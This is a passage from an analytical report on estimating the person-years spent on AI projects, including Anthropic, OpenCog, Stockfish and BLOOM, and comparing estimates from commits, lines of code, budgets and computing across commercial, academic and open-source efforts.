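Here *E*(*t*) is the person-years worked in year *t*, and *a*(*t*) is output per person in that year relative to that of a person working without AI. This measure resembles the quality-adjusted researcher year, but it adjusts for the tools instead of the researcher. The table applies it to Anthropic's 3,600 technical person-years, about 2,150 of them in 2026, and sets *a*(*t*) to 1 for years before 2026.

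| Output per person in 2026 | Human person-years in 2026 | Adjusted, 2026 | Adjusted, 2021–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,150 | 2,150 | 3,600 |
| 1.3 | 2,150 | 2,800 | 4,300 |
| 2 | 2,150 | 4,300 | 5,800 |
| 3 | 2,150 | 6,450 | 7,900 |

METR's result measures how fast the models improve, not how much each person produces, so it cannot go directly into the first column. If AI caused 80 per cent of the rise from 1 to 1.9, progress without it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.6. If λ in Whitfill and Wu's model is 1, that corresponds to 1.6 times as much labour. If λ is 0.5, it corresponds to 1.6 squared, or 2.6 times as much, because extra people partly duplicate one another's work. METR's result is therefore consistent with an adjusted total for 2026 of about 3,400 to 5,600 person-years, before allowing for uncertainty in the result itself.

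When Anthropic's staff use Claude for research, the cost appears in the company's spending on computing. An estimate that includes all of that spending and also adds Claude's work to the labour total counts the same work twice. The safest record keeps human person-years unadjusted, lists the computing used by research agents separately, and notes the year. This lets readers compare a person-year from 2026 with one from 1986 as the same amount of human time, without implying that both produced the same amount of research.

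## Open-source projects: counting volunteers and irregular work

Frontier laboratories have payrolls but keep their code private. Open-source projects usually publish their code and a record of who made each change, but they have no payroll covering everyone who contributes. Many contributors are volunteers or have an employer elsewhere, and nobody records their hours, so there is little evidence of how long their work took.

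### OpenCog and the companies before it

OpenCog is a design for general intelligence that has gone through two companies, an open-source project and a complete rewrite. Ben Goertzel, a former professor of mathematics and computer science, began programming the first version in April 1997, and that year he also co-founded the company later called Webmind. He thought of a mind as a network of small programs that look for patterns in one another and create new programs from what they find. The company's first paid employee was Pei Wang, whose reasoning system NARS became the model for one of Webmind's modules.

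*Digital Intuition*, by Goertzel, Wang and colleagues, describes an AI team of about 45 people in March 2001, with 30 in Brazil, 14 in New York and one in Melbourne. *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001) gives a peak of 50. If the team grew steadily to that peak from the six co-founders in mid-1998, it supplied 77 person-years, and some earlier part-time work brings the total to about 80. Goertzel (2001) puts the whole company at 130 people at one point, including those who built and sold products for sorting documents and predicting financial markets.

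Webmind's money came from a co-founder's family, readers of a newspaper article and venture capitalists. It ran out in April 2001 after a media company withdrew from a deal. Several dozen of the AI staff kept working without pay, so a count based on payroll would miss that work.

Goertzel founded Novamente the same year. *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) mentions a team that included 15 programmers and scientists. *Ben Goertzel* (Conscious Robots, 2008) gives more than 20 people and names clients such as Northrop Grumman and the US Centers for Disease Control. The clients paid for most of the work and shaped it. Goertzel later admitted that his colleagues had largely built the parts of the design that suited Novamente's projects.

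In 2008 OpenCog became an open-source project with its own foundation. Novamente's client work, student stipends and research grants paid for a handful of developers. From 2017 SingularityNET, a company Goertzel co-founded, also funded the work. It raised $36 million by selling digital tokens, but it was also building a marketplace for AI services. OpenCog's developers then started again with Hyperon, which *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes as a mostly new system based on similar principles.

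| Stage | Assumption | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Webmind's AI team, 1997–2001 | 6 people growing to 50 | 80 |
| Novamente, 2001–07 | 15 people × 7 years × one-third on the design | 35 |
| OpenCog, 2008–20 | 7 full-time equivalents × 13 years | 91 |
| Hyperon, 2021–26 | 14 authors of the 2023 paper × 6 years × 0.5 | 42 |
| **Total** | | **248** |

Only the Webmind row has good staffing evidence. A fair range for the whole effort is 150 to 400 person-years (graded as inferred), similar to university-run designs such as Soar. The effort counts as sustained because Goertzel and his main ideas were there throughout, though hardly any of the code lasted.

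### Stockfish and its donated computers

Stockfish is a chess program that anyone can use, copy or improve, and it has no company behind it. According to Stockfish's *About*, Marco Costalba started it in November 2008 from Glaurung, an earlier program by Tord Romstad, who soon joined him along with Joona Kiiski. The project continued after Romstad left around 2011 and Costalba stepped down in 2014. Stockfish's *Governance and responsibilities* lists three active maintainers, who decide which changes to accept.

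Since 2013, Stockfish's volunteers have tested their ideas on Fishtest, a system that spreads test games over other volunteers' computers. Before that, Costalba tested every change himself, and other people's ideas had to wait for him. Now someone proposes a change, perhaps to a single number in the search, and Fishtest plays the altered program against the current one until the results are clear enough to accept or reject the change. This can take tens of thousands of games. Stockfish gained 120 rating points in Fishtest's first year.

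By November 2026, Fishtest had used more than 20,900 years of processor time to play over 10 billion games. This time does not count as person-years, since volunteers can leave their computers running overnight. At an assumed two cents per processor-hour, the donated time would have cost about $3.7 million. It should be recorded separately, like the frontier laboratories' spending on chips.

Stockfish relies on a second volunteer project, Leela Chess Zero. In 2020 Stockfish began using a small neural network to evaluate positions, and in 2023 it dropped its hand-written evaluation rules. Stockfish's announcement of version 18 mentions more than 100 billion training positions that Leela had evaluated. A count of Stockfish's contributors leaves out the people who built Leela or donated computing time to train it.

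Stockfish is the strongest chess program that runs on ordinary processors. On the best hardware, version 18 could examine over 500 million positions a second, compared with 200 million for Deep Blue's 480 special chips. Version 19, released in September 2026, is up to 44 rating points stronger, according to its developers. A 44-point lead means scoring about 56 per cent against the older version.

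### BLOOM: a thousand people for a year

The BigScience collaboration released the language model BLOOM in July 2022. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, coordinated the work from May 2021, and more than 1,000 researchers signed up. Most had jobs at universities or companies and joined working groups on tasks such as choosing texts, checking for personal data, or designing the network. French public research bodies provided computing worth about €3 million. The final training run used 384 chips for almost four months.

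BigScience met its main goal. BLOOM was about as large as GPT-3, handled 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and was available for anyone to download. Other open models soon outperformed it.

BLOOM received perhaps 50 person-years of work, with a possible range of 30 to 100. This figure is inferred by assuming that 40 people spent half their time on the project for 14 months (23 person-years), another 350 gave one day a month for a year (18), and 600 more gave three days each (8). The paper on BLOOM has nearly 400 authors, most of whom probably gave the project an occasional day. Counting all 1,000 participants as full-time for 14 months would give about 1,170 person-years. The estimate depends mostly on the size of the core group, which can't be determined from the participant count.

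### Why contributor counts mislead

Stockfish shows how many answers there can be to the question of how many people work on a project:

| Who counts | People |
|---|---|
| Active maintainers | 3 |
| People whose changes entered the main code, year to September 2025 | 54 |
| Authors of the code up to version 15.1, besides the founders and the network's inventors | 196 |
| Developers registered on Fishtest, July 2024 | 363 |
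| Volunteers lending computers to Fishtest, July 2024 | 2,226 |

The second figure is from Open Hub, a website that analyses open-source code, and the last three are from the Chessprogramming wiki. None of the figures is wrong, but multiplying any of them by the project's 18 years would give the wrong number of person-years.

A few people usually do most of the work. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / opencog / opencog* lists 164 authors and 25,327 commits (sets of changes) for OpenCog's main code repository. The average is 154 commits per author, but the site's "distribution score" of 0.544 means that one person made 46 per cent of the commits. Without that person, the average falls to 85. The imbalance is even greater in AtomSpace, the part of OpenCog that stores knowledge, where one developer submitted 105 of the 111 proposed changes that Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / opencog / atomspace issue stats* records.

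Paid work is also hard to identify, because a commit normally shows a name and an e-mail address but not whether the contributor was paid. Novamente's programmers, a professor and a hobbyist can all look the same in OpenCog's commit history. Some contributors fall between paid staff and volunteers. Around 2009, Google paid students $4,500 to spend three months on open-source projects, including OpenCog, according to a notice on Open Hub. If the students worked full time, that is $18,000 per person-year, less than a tenth of the loaded cost used for CALO.

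Even dated records of each person's activity can mislead. Open Hub's profile of one OpenCog developer lists "coding time" for each programming language, including almost 19 years for one and over 20 for another. These figures add up to more than a century because the periods overlap. Someone who used a language over a span of 20 years may also have spent much less time than that working in it.

### An estimate from commits

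*Estimating Development Effort in Free/Open Source Software Projects by Mining Software Repositories* (Robles, González-Barahona and colleagues, 2014) uses the imbalance between contributors to estimate effort. In OpenStack, the cloud computing software it studied, just under 8 per cent of contributors made 80 per cent of the commits. If researchers can identify and count the full-time developers accurately, even a large error in everyone else's time changes the total only slightly.

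The method needs a threshold, *t*, for the number of commits that a full-time developer makes in six months. Anyone who reaches it counts as six person-months, and someone with fewer commits counts in proportion:

*E* = Σ 6 × min(*a*ᵢ / *t*, 1)

Here *a*ᵢ is the number of commits person *i* made in the six months, and *E* is in person-months. To find *t*, Robles and colleagues asked OpenStack's developers how many hours they worked on the project. They received 131 replies to 1,407 e-mails and compared the answers with the commit records. A threshold of 9 or 10 commits worked best, correctly classifying 78 per cent of people as full-time or not. Some companies count a whole person-month for anyone who makes a single commit in a month. With a threshold of one commit, the method identified every full-time developer, but only about 40 per cent of the people it labelled full-time actually worked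 full-time.

The records also needed cleaning first. The 1,840 names in them belonged to 1,410 people, because many people had used more than one e-mail address. Automated programs had made almost a quarter of the commits.

Open Hub counted 422 commits to Stockfish by 54 people in the year to September 2025, but it doesn't list how many each person made. The Ecosyste.ms page *stockfish* lists how many changes each person proposed, and the top five people proposed half of them. The estimate below assumes that five people also made half of the commits, divided equally among them, and that the other 49 people divided the rest equally.

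| Contributors | Commits | Person-years if full time means 20 commits a year | Person-years if it means 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 209 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Next 10 | 109 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Other 39 | 104 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| **Total** | **422** | **15.6** | **7.0** |

The threshold of 20 commits a year comes from OpenStack and implies 90 hours per commit, which seems too much for a change that may affect only a few lines and that other people's computers test. A threshold of 60 allows 30 hours per commit, including time spent on failed ideas. The figure of 60 is a guess, because nobody has surveyed Stockfish's developers as Robles and colleagues surveyed OpenStack's.

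RepositoryStats' *official-stockfish / Stockfish* lists 6,453 commits by March 2025. At the recent rate, the total would be about 7,200 by the end of 2026. At 30 hours per commit, that is 216,000 hours, or 120 person-years since 2008. Ten hours per commit would give 40 person-years, and OpenStack's threshold would give about 270. These figures leave out Fishtest and the program that trains the network, which are in other repositories. The estimate is inferred, and narrowing it much would require asking the developers about their hours.

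A threshold from one project can be useless for another. OpenCog's developers made about four times as many commits as Stockfish's, mostly because they committed their work in smaller pieces and their changes did not have to pass Fishtest. At OpenStack's rate of 90 hours per commit, OpenCog's 25,327 commits would come to 1,270 person-years, about five times the estimate for the whole lineage since 1997. The cap on each person's time would remove some of the excess, but only for the busiest people.

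### An estimate from lines of code

Some estimators use only the size of the finished code. The usual formula is Basic COCOMO, short for Constructive Cost Model, which the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981:

person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.05

The exponent is slightly above 1, so doubling the code a little more than doubles the labour. This allows for some of the extra coordination that Brooks described. Luckey explains in *Estimated resources calculation* that Open Hub uses the formula to estimate what a project would cost.

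Webmind is a good test of the formula because the size of its team gives a separate estimate of 80 person-years. By early 2001 its system had over 750,000 lines of code. Raising 750 to the power of 1.05 and multiplying by 2.4 gives 2,506 person-months, or 209 person-years, which is 2.6 times the staffing estimate. The other divisions may have written some of the code, but the formula is also very sensitive to the kind of project. Boehm's figures for systems with strict technical constraints, 3.6 and 1.20 instead of 2.4 and 1.05, would give almost 850 person-years for the same code.

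As the company collapsed, one of its Brazilian engineers rewrote the system's most important part, its reasoning code, in about 5,000 lines of a faster language.

| Code | Lines | COCOMO (person-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Webmind's system, early 2001 | 750,000 | 209 |
| Its core, rewritten | 5,000 | 1.1 |
| OpenCog's main repository | 57,966 | 14 |
| The same repository with a copied library of 100,000 lines | 157,966 | 41 |

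One person-year may be roughly right for typing and testing the new core. But Goertzel pointed out that the team knew what those 5,000 lines should be only because of years of research. Most of that research went into approaches that the team tried and dropped, which don't appear in the final code. COCOMO was meant for software whose builders know roughly what to build from the start, so it can underestimate the work in research projects, where even a short program can take a long time to work out.

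Open Hub's figure of 14 person-years for OpenCog is too low for a related reason. The formula counts only the code left in the repository, and developers had deleted most of what they wrote or moved it to other repositories, such as AtomSpace. After more than 25,000 commits, the repository holds about 58,000 lines, or 2.3 per commit. Goertzel joked that when he sent code to Webmind's programmers in Brazil, they would return a new version with three of his original lines. Stockfish's developers removed its hand-written evaluation rules in 2023, which would have lowered a COCOMO estimate even though the change reflected years of additional work.

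Copied code, by contrast, inflates the estimate. Adding someone else's library to a repository can take an afternoon, yet it almost triples the estimate in the last row of the table. Open Hub's *Estimated Cost* therefore advises users to exclude outside libraries and files that aren't code. BigScience trained BLOOM with an adapted copy of software from Nvidia and Microsoft, so the size of its code would mostly reflect those companies' work. Generated code also inflates the estimate, since a program can turn a short description of a data format into thousands of lines.

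AI systems have made this problem much worse. If an AI agent writes 10,000 lines and a person spends a week checking them, COCOMO gives 2.2 person-years for about 40 hours of human work. Commit counts are also unreliable, since an agent can make dozens of commits a day under its user's name. Open Hub counted 2,807 commits to AtomSpace in the year to January 2026, up from 667 the year before, while the number of contributors rose from one to three. The rise could reflect more people, smaller commits or better tools, and it is impossible to tell which from the count alone. Anyone using these methods for recent work needs to know how the developers wrote the code.

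Open Hub warns that the COCOMO formula suits large institutions better than scattered volunteers. It also prices each person-year at about $55,000, which covers salary but not benefits or overhead. For most open-source AI projects, COCOMO is probably useful only as a rough check on the effort spent on conventional, handwritten code, and it shouldn't set the range of person-years.

### What OpenCog's developers thought remained

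OpenCog's developers have forecast the labour they needed several times. In March 2001, Goertzel expected Webmind's AI team to finish a program that could hold highly intelligent conversations in English within one to three years. With 45 people, that meant 45 to 135 more person-years. The company closed within weeks, so the forecast was never tested. But more staff might not have helped much. The system was hundreds of times too slow to teach, and the team could adjust its hundreds of interacting settings only by running slow experiments.

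In 2010 Goertzel published a new plan for 33 people to spend five years building an AI with roughly the abilities of a toddler, a total of 165 person-years. He expected it to cost $25 million in the United States, at $130,000 a year for each person plus computers and an office. He said it might take three to eight years, or about 100 to 265 person-years.

The remaining work had therefore not shrunk. In 2001 Goertzel had called the thinking machine three-quarters finished. Nine years and perhaps 55 person-years later, he thought that about 40 per cent of the design existed in code. The two percentages refer to different versions of the design, and he had learned much about what it needed. But his estimate of the work left rose while the work was being done, so the earlier estimate probably had little basis.

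Goertzel never got the team of 33 he asked for. By the estimates above, OpenCog and Hyperon received about 110 person-years between 2011 and 2026. That is two-thirds of what he had requested, spread across three times as many years and interrupted by a rewrite. Nobody tested the plan as he proposed it, as his supporters can fairly point out. But a 2011 timeline projected that OpenCog would reach full human-level intelligence between 2019 and 2021, and by 2019 its developers had no system close to that.

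Linas Vepstas, one of OpenCog's main developers, was more cautious when a member of its mailing list asked how many person-years an AGI would take. He replied that the project needed "some dozens of man-years" to get over the next few hurdles (Pell and Vepstas, 2017, *How big is an AGI*). He could not see beyond those because the next steps depended on research that nobody had done yet. He added that it had seemed since the 1970s as if only a few hurdles remained. His answer is less useful to a funder than the figure of 165 person-years, but it better describes what the developers knew.

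Hyperon's developers have since released a first test version, Hyperon Alpha 1. The ASI Alliance, a group of organisations that includes SingularityNET, announced it at a conference in Lisbon in November 2025, about ten years after the toddler was due under the 2010 plan. IT Brief Australia reports that the release includes improved versions of AtomSpace and of MeTTa, Hyperon's programming language. The alliance describes it as a place for researchers to experiment with logic, neural networks and simulated evolution.

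## How to compare commercial, academic and open-source efforts

OpenCog and its predecessors received about 250 person-years, AlphaGo about 30 and Google DeepMind about 24,700. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first covers one line of designs, the second covers a single program up to one match, and the third covers everyone on a company's payroll. The table lists the cases roughly from smallest to largest and leaves cells empty where there is no good evidence.

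| Case | Kind | Years | Peak team | Person-years | Money | Evidence | Who counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Company | 2014–16 | Up to 20 | 20–40 | | Inferred | Authors, to the Lee Sedol match |
| Deep Blue | Company | 1985–97 | 6 | 30–50 | | Partly cross-checked | Students and IBM team |
| AlphaFold 2 | Company | 2018–20 | Up to 34 | 25–70 | | Inferred | Authors, second version only |
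| NARS | University | 1990s–2020s | | 25–70 | | Inferred | Professor and students |
| BLOOM | Open source | 2021–22 | | 30–100 | €3 million (computing only) | Inferred | All participants |
| Watson | Company | 2006–11 | 25 | 75–120 | $30 million | Core single-source, rest inferred | IBM team and helpers |
| Stockfish | Open source | 2008–26 | | 40–270 | | Inferred | Main code only |
| GPT-4 | Company | 2021–23 | | 100–300 | | Inferred | Credited contributors |
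| Speech Understanding Research | Government | 1971–76 | | 170–330 | $15 million | Inferred | All funded groups |
| OpenCog | Open source | 1997–2026 | 50 | 150–400 | | Inferred | Webmind's AI team to Hyperon |
| Soar | University | 1981–2025 | About 20 | 200–450 | | Inferred | Groups that built it |
| ACT-R | University | 1970s–2020s | | 200–500 | | Inferred | Core design |
| MCC | Company | 1983–89 | | 230–700 | | Inferred | AI work only |
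| CALO | Government | 2003–08 | | 600–1,000 | $150 million | Inferred | SRI and partners |
| Alvey | Government | 1983–88 | | 800–1,200 | | Inferred | AI work only |
| Blue Brain | University | 2005–24 | | 1,000–1,800 | | Inferred | All staff |
| Cyc | Company | 1984–2022 | At least 55 | 1,400–2,000 | $200 million | Single source | All staff |
| Fifth Generation | Government | 1982–93 | 590 | 2,000–3,500 | ¥54 billion | Inferred | ICOT and companies |
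| Strategic Computing | Government | 1984–88 | | 2,200–3,500 | $435 million | Inferred | AI work only |
| Human Brain Project | University | 2013–23 | Up to 500 | 2,500–5,000 | €600 million | Inferred | All research areas |
| Anthropic | Company | 2021–26 | At least 5,300 | 6,000–8,000 | | Single source | All staff |
| OpenAI | Company | 2015–26 | About 7,000 | 9,000–14,000 | | Inferred | All staff |
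| Waymo | Company | 2009–26 | About 3,000 | 15,000–30,000 | | Inferred | All staff |
| Google DeepMind | Company | 2010–26 | About 7,500 | 17,000–32,000 | | Inferred | All staff |

Apart from the two brain simulation projects, no university or open-source effort in the table received more than 500 person-years. Some rows overlap, so adding up the column would count some work twice. OpenAI's total includes GPT-4, Google DeepMind's includes AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, and Cyc's early staff worked at MCC.

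### Matching boundaries and removing other work

The first correction is to count the same kinds of work for both projects. Cyc's 1,600 person-years are about five times Soar's 310, but Cyc's figure includes work for paying customers, while Soar's leaves out the spin-off company SoarTech. If only work that advanced each design counts, Cyc received about 925 person-years (the middle of its range), three times as much as Soar. If work by companies and outside users also counts, Soar's total rises to about 1,420 and the two are nearly equal. Both of these broader totals are uncertain, so Soar may have received more.

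This correction is sound, although some of its inputs are guesses. The right boundary depends on whether the question is how far people have developed a design or how much labour the design has supported.

Related projects are harder to separate when people move between them. Fitzgerald and colleagues list several examples, including Paul Rosenbloom, who helped build Soar and then led a separate architecture called Sigma, and Patrick Hammer, who worked on NARS and then started a variation of it called ANSNA. Under the rule used for CALO, inherited work counts only if the same group did it towards the same aim, so Soar's total should not include Sigma. Whether NARS's total should include ANSNA is less clear, but ANSNA is too small to make much difference.

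The second correction removes work other than research and engineering. A university project's total includes little work by accountants or lawyers, because the university employs them to serve all its projects, and a volunteer project may have none. A frontier laboratory's headcount includes them along with its sales staff. The estimate of 3,600 technical person-years for Anthropic is based on the assumption that researchers and engineers made up half the staff in 2025 and 2026.

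Job advertisements provide a rough check on that assumption. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) sorts the vacancies at leading laboratories in early March 2026 by type of work. At Anthropic, 12 per cent were in research and 31 per cent were in sales and related work, the latter up from 17 per cent a year earlier. If the staff in 2025 and 2026, who supplied 5,900 of Anthropic's 6,900 person-years, had the same mix of jobs as those vacancies, excluding the sales jobs in those two years would lower the total to about 5,100 person-years. Counting only the research jobs in those two years would lower it to about 1,700.

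The figure of 3,600 falls between these limits, as expected, because it should include engineers but exclude many other staff. But the limits are too far apart for us to tell whether half is right. Vacancies are also a poor guide to existing staff, as Denain and Hutcheson point out, because one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none.

The correction matters most when companies are organised differently. Google's existing sales organisation sells DeepMind's models, while OpenAI has to employ its own salespeople. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database of company staff, revenue and computing, warns that for this reason the two headcounts are not directly comparable. Google DeepMind has used 2.2 times as much labour as OpenAI counting all staff, and 3.1 times as much counting only researchers and engineers, though the second figure relies on guesses about the share of technical staff at each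 company.

Outsourcing creates a similar problem. In March 2026 the AI company xAI was advertising 27 jobs producing training data, work that other laboratories mostly leave to contractors. Epoch AI looks for counts of permanent, full-time staff, so a headcount would include people hired for these jobs at xAI but not contractors doing the same work elsewhere.

### Correcting money for prices and pay

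Adjusted for inflation, CALO cost about 2.3 times as much as Speech Understanding Research. The unadjusted ratio is ten, because CALO cost $150 million and the speech programme cost $15 million. But American consumer prices rose about 4.4-fold between 1973 and 2005, so the speech programme cost about $66 million in the prices of CALO's time.

The central labour estimates are 750 person-years for CALO and 240 for the speech programme, a ratio of 3.1. This is higher than 2.3 only because the estimates used different loaded costs per person. The speech programme's estimate used MCC's cost, about $275,000 in 2005 prices, whereas CALO's used $200,000. At CALO's rate, the speech programme would have received 330 person-years, the top of its range. MCC's cost was probably high for software, so the lower ratio may well be more accurate.

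Dividing each budget by what that employer paid per person-year in that year is a sound method wherever pay records exist. Adjusting budgets with a price index is not enough when pay has risen much faster than prices. Between DeepMind in 2016 and Anthropic in 2026, the cost of a person-year rose more than fivefold, while consumer prices rose by less than half.

Comparing foreign budgets also requires choosing an exchange rate. The Fifth Generation's ¥54 billion comes to $417 million at the rate near the end of the project, but about half that at the rate when it began. Epoch AI converts currencies at the rate on the relevant date and does not adjust for inflation, so anyone using its database to compare projects decades apart has to make that adjustment separately.

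The money a company raises does not measure its effort. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its October 2026 filing and still had $131 billion of it. The $10 billion difference understates what it spent, because customers had paid for much of its work. The money cells for the frontier laboratories are therefore empty.

### Inherited work and computing

Most projects use tools or data that other people made. One way to account for this is to estimate how much labour each project would have needed to make them itself. Deep Blue's designers borrowed from Belle, which took about one person-year, so including it would raise Deep Blue's total of 40 person-years by 2.5 per cent. Recreating the protein structures that AlphaFold 2 learned from would take perhaps 85,000 person-years, about 1,800 times the labour spent on AlphaFold 2 itself.

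Counting only part of the work behind the archive toward AlphaFold 2 doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows what a fair share would be, and even a thousandth would be more than the work on the project itself. It is therefore best to list inherited work next to the total, with an estimate of its size where one exists.

The separate line matters especially when comparing trained networks with hand-written systems. Cyc's line would be almost empty, while Stockfish's would list Leela Chess Zero's training positions and BLOOM's would list the software from Nvidia and Microsoft.

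Computing also belongs on its own line. Dividing it by the labour shows how unequal two person-years can be.

| Effort | Computing | Person-years | Computing per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 2008–26 | $3.7 million (donated) | 120 | $31,000 |
| BLOOM, 2021–22 | €3 million | 50 | €60,000 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | 1,700 | $5.3 million |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $50 billion | 5,500 | $9.1 million |

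OpenAI's figure is what the company has committed to spend, according to Epoch AI, and is roughly triple its 2025 budget. Both companies also use their computers to answer customers' requests, so less is available to researchers. Even if OpenAI devoted only a tenth to research, that would be almost 30 times as much computing per person-year as Stockfish's volunteers used.

Counting chips avoids some of the trouble with prices. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. OpenAI had about 4,000 staff at the end of 2025, which works out to roughly 425 chips per employee. Google DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million, or 150 to 385 per employee, because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between the laboratory and its other businesses. Listing computing separately is the safest of these adjustments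 because nobody has to decide how many chips equal a researcher.

### Weighting for quality

Adjusting for researcher quality is the least reliable correction. Doctoral students supplied 173 of Soar's 307 person-years. If a student's year is worth half of an experienced researcher's, Soar's total falls to about 220. If it is worth one and a half times as much, because students are closer to the newest methods, the total rises to about 390. Both weights are plausible, and the difference between the two totals covers most of the total's existing range.

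Weighting person-years by published work still requires a choice of measure, and that choice can favour industry or academia. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, analysed AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020. Among papers published in 2015, those by industry teams were 74 per cent more likely than those by academic teams to be in the most-cited tenth. But academic teams drew on more unusual combinations of earlier work, a common measure of novelty. In 2020 their median score on this measure was 2.8 times that of industry teams.

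If the citation figures were used as weights, a company's paper would count as about 1.7 academic papers, while the novelty figures would make it count as about a third of one. A third measure favours companies much more strongly: in a set of notable language and vision models, industry teams produced 25 that led their field in 2022, and academic teams produced 2. Much of that difference probably comes from computing, which already has its own line, so using the difference as a quality weight would count the computing twice.

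None of these measures counts hours worked. A paper can take one person a month or twenty people a year, so the best record is still a plain total of person-years with a note on the staff.

### Why person-years do not simply add

Even after every correction, a person-year in a team of six is not interchangeable with one in a team of six hundred. The best-known reason is Brooks's law, which *The Mythical Man-Month* states as "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". In a team of *n* people, the number of pairs who may need to talk is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of the team's size.

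To see how this could make a larger team do less, suppose that each person has to spend 1 per cent of their working time, or a little over 20 minutes a week, keeping up with each colleague. Each person has *n* − 1 colleagues, so in a year the team gets through

*n* × [1 − 0.01(*n* − 1)]

person-years of useful work. The last column of the table divides the same people into groups of five. Members talk only within their group, and one leader from each group talks to the other leaders.

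| Team size | Pairs | Useful work if everyone talks to everyone | Useful work in groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| 25 | 300 | 19.0 | 23.8 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 25.5 | 47.1 |
| 75 | 2,775 | 19.5 | 69.9 |

If each person loses 1 per cent of their time to every colleague they have to talk to, a team of 75 in which everyone talks to everyone gets about as much done as a team of 25. Having people talk only within groups of five removes almost all of the loss. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, but the pattern is the same for any fixed loss of time per colleague, and the main question is how far the work can be divided.

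The work on Watson and Stockfish divided well among contributors, while Cycorp's larger teams usually got less done. Nobody has measured how much coordination time each added colleague required on any of these projects, so correcting their totals for it would be another guess. Peak team size at least shows which projects could have lost a lot of time to coordination.

The other part of Brooks's argument, that training newcomers takes time, is easier to see. Anthropic had about 1,800 staff in September 2025 and 5,300 a year later, so about two-thirds of its staff, or more if anyone left, had been there for less than a year.

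Adding up separate projects can also be misleading. Soar, ACT-R, NARS and OpenCog received roughly 950 person-years between them, about as much as went into Cyc's original aim. But none of the four received that much on its own, and much of the work overlapped because each group built its own memory and its own way of reasoning.

Liang and colleagues found that the average number of authors on an AI paper rose steadily from 2005 to 2020 for academic, industry and mixed teams. Part of the rise may come from crediting more people for small contributions. An estimator who uses author lists from different decades should therefore not assume that each author spent the same share of their time on the project, because a share that was right for a short list in 2005 could be much too high for a long one in 2020.

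### A common scale for all projects

The best attempt to put every kind of project on one scale comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American research organisation. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active projects working towards AGI. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 with a wider search and found 72 projects in 37 countries. They placed each project in one of five size classes, based mainly on its number of full-time staff.

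The last column of the table gives estimates of the full-time equivalents in 2020 for the cases covered here.

| Class | Full-time staff, roughly | Projects in 2020 | Cases, with estimated staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Up to 5 | 30 | |
| Small-medium | 5–15 | 23 | NARS (1–2) |
| Medium | 15–30 | 13 | Soar (5), OpenCog (7), ACT-R (4–10), Cyc (25–55) |
| Medium-large | 30–50 | 2 | |
| Large | 50 or more | 4 | Blue Brain (80–100), OpenAI (140), Human Brain Project (250–500), DeepMind (1,050) |

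The survey is useful because it covers universities, companies, governments and volunteers with the same method, and because its appendix explains how each project was coded, so readers can disagree. But its size classes measure staff at one point in time, so they can't replace person-years. Soar and Cyc are both classed as medium, although one has probably received several times as much labour as the other.

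The four university and open-source designs fall below their classes, partly because Fitzgerald and colleagues considered part-time workers, outside collaborators, publications, funding and achievements as well as staff. A well-known project with many users could therefore rank higher than its staff numbers alone would place it. Fitzgerald and colleagues also counted SoarTech as part of Soar, which makes Soar larger than the university groups alone. The low end of the Cyc estimate, which leaves out half the staff as working mainly for customers, fits the survey's class.

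When a project did not list its staff, the researchers looked for them on LinkedIn. This is a sensible way to tell a one-person hobby from a company of 40. It works less well for part-time projects, because a profile usually gives an employer and dates but not the hours spent on each task, so it doesn't provide the time share needed to convert a headcount into person-years. It also misses people who don't use the site and may include some who left without updating their profiles.

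Much of the rest of the sizing depends on judgement. Microsoft's AI research group brought together more than 100 researchers, but the survey puts it in the medium-large class because much of its work was unrelated to AGI. Between the two surveys, ten projects changed size class only because the method had changed. Soar went from medium-large to medium and NARS from medium to small-medium, though neither had necessarily lost anyone. A difference of one class is therefore weak evidence that one project was larger than another.

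The survey leaves out projects that only did deep learning, unless they said they were trying to build AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues explained that there were too many to examine individually, and that experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. This was practical in 2020, but it excluded much of the labour that mattered most for later systems. Google Brain, for example, appears only in an appendix of other notable projects, as a group focused on narrow AI. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that the picture would look substantially different if AGI could come from deep learning.

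The top size class causes the largest errors because it includes every project with 50 or more people. Blue Brain and DeepMind are both in it, although DeepMind had more than ten times as many staff. According to the survey, the largest projects were over 100 times the size of the smallest, some of which had less than one full-time person. If the smallest had half a full-time person, DeepMind was about 2,000 times as large.

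This affects any estimate of the labour in the whole field. If the small projects averaged two people and those in each of the next three classes averaged the midpoint of their size range, those 68 projects would have had about 660 full-time staff. Counting each of the four large projects as 50 people brings the total to 860. Using the estimates in the table instead brings it to about 2,300, with about 70 per cent of the staff in the four large projects.

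A scale for 2026 would need much wider classes than the survey's, such as under 5, 5–50, 50–500, 500–5,000 and over 5,000 full-time equivalents. Many of the estimates here could be wrong by a factor of about two, which is enough to move a project up or down one of the survey's middle classes. If each class covered a factor of ten, most projects would still be in the correct class despite errors of this size.

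GCRI does not seem to have published a later edition. The nearest thing to a successor is Epoch AI's database, which Epoch was still updating in November 2026. It gives actual staff numbers, rates how reliable each report is, and records computing separately. But it covers only companies that develop large general-purpose models, so it leaves out Soar and OpenCog, and it has no formal rule for which companies to include.

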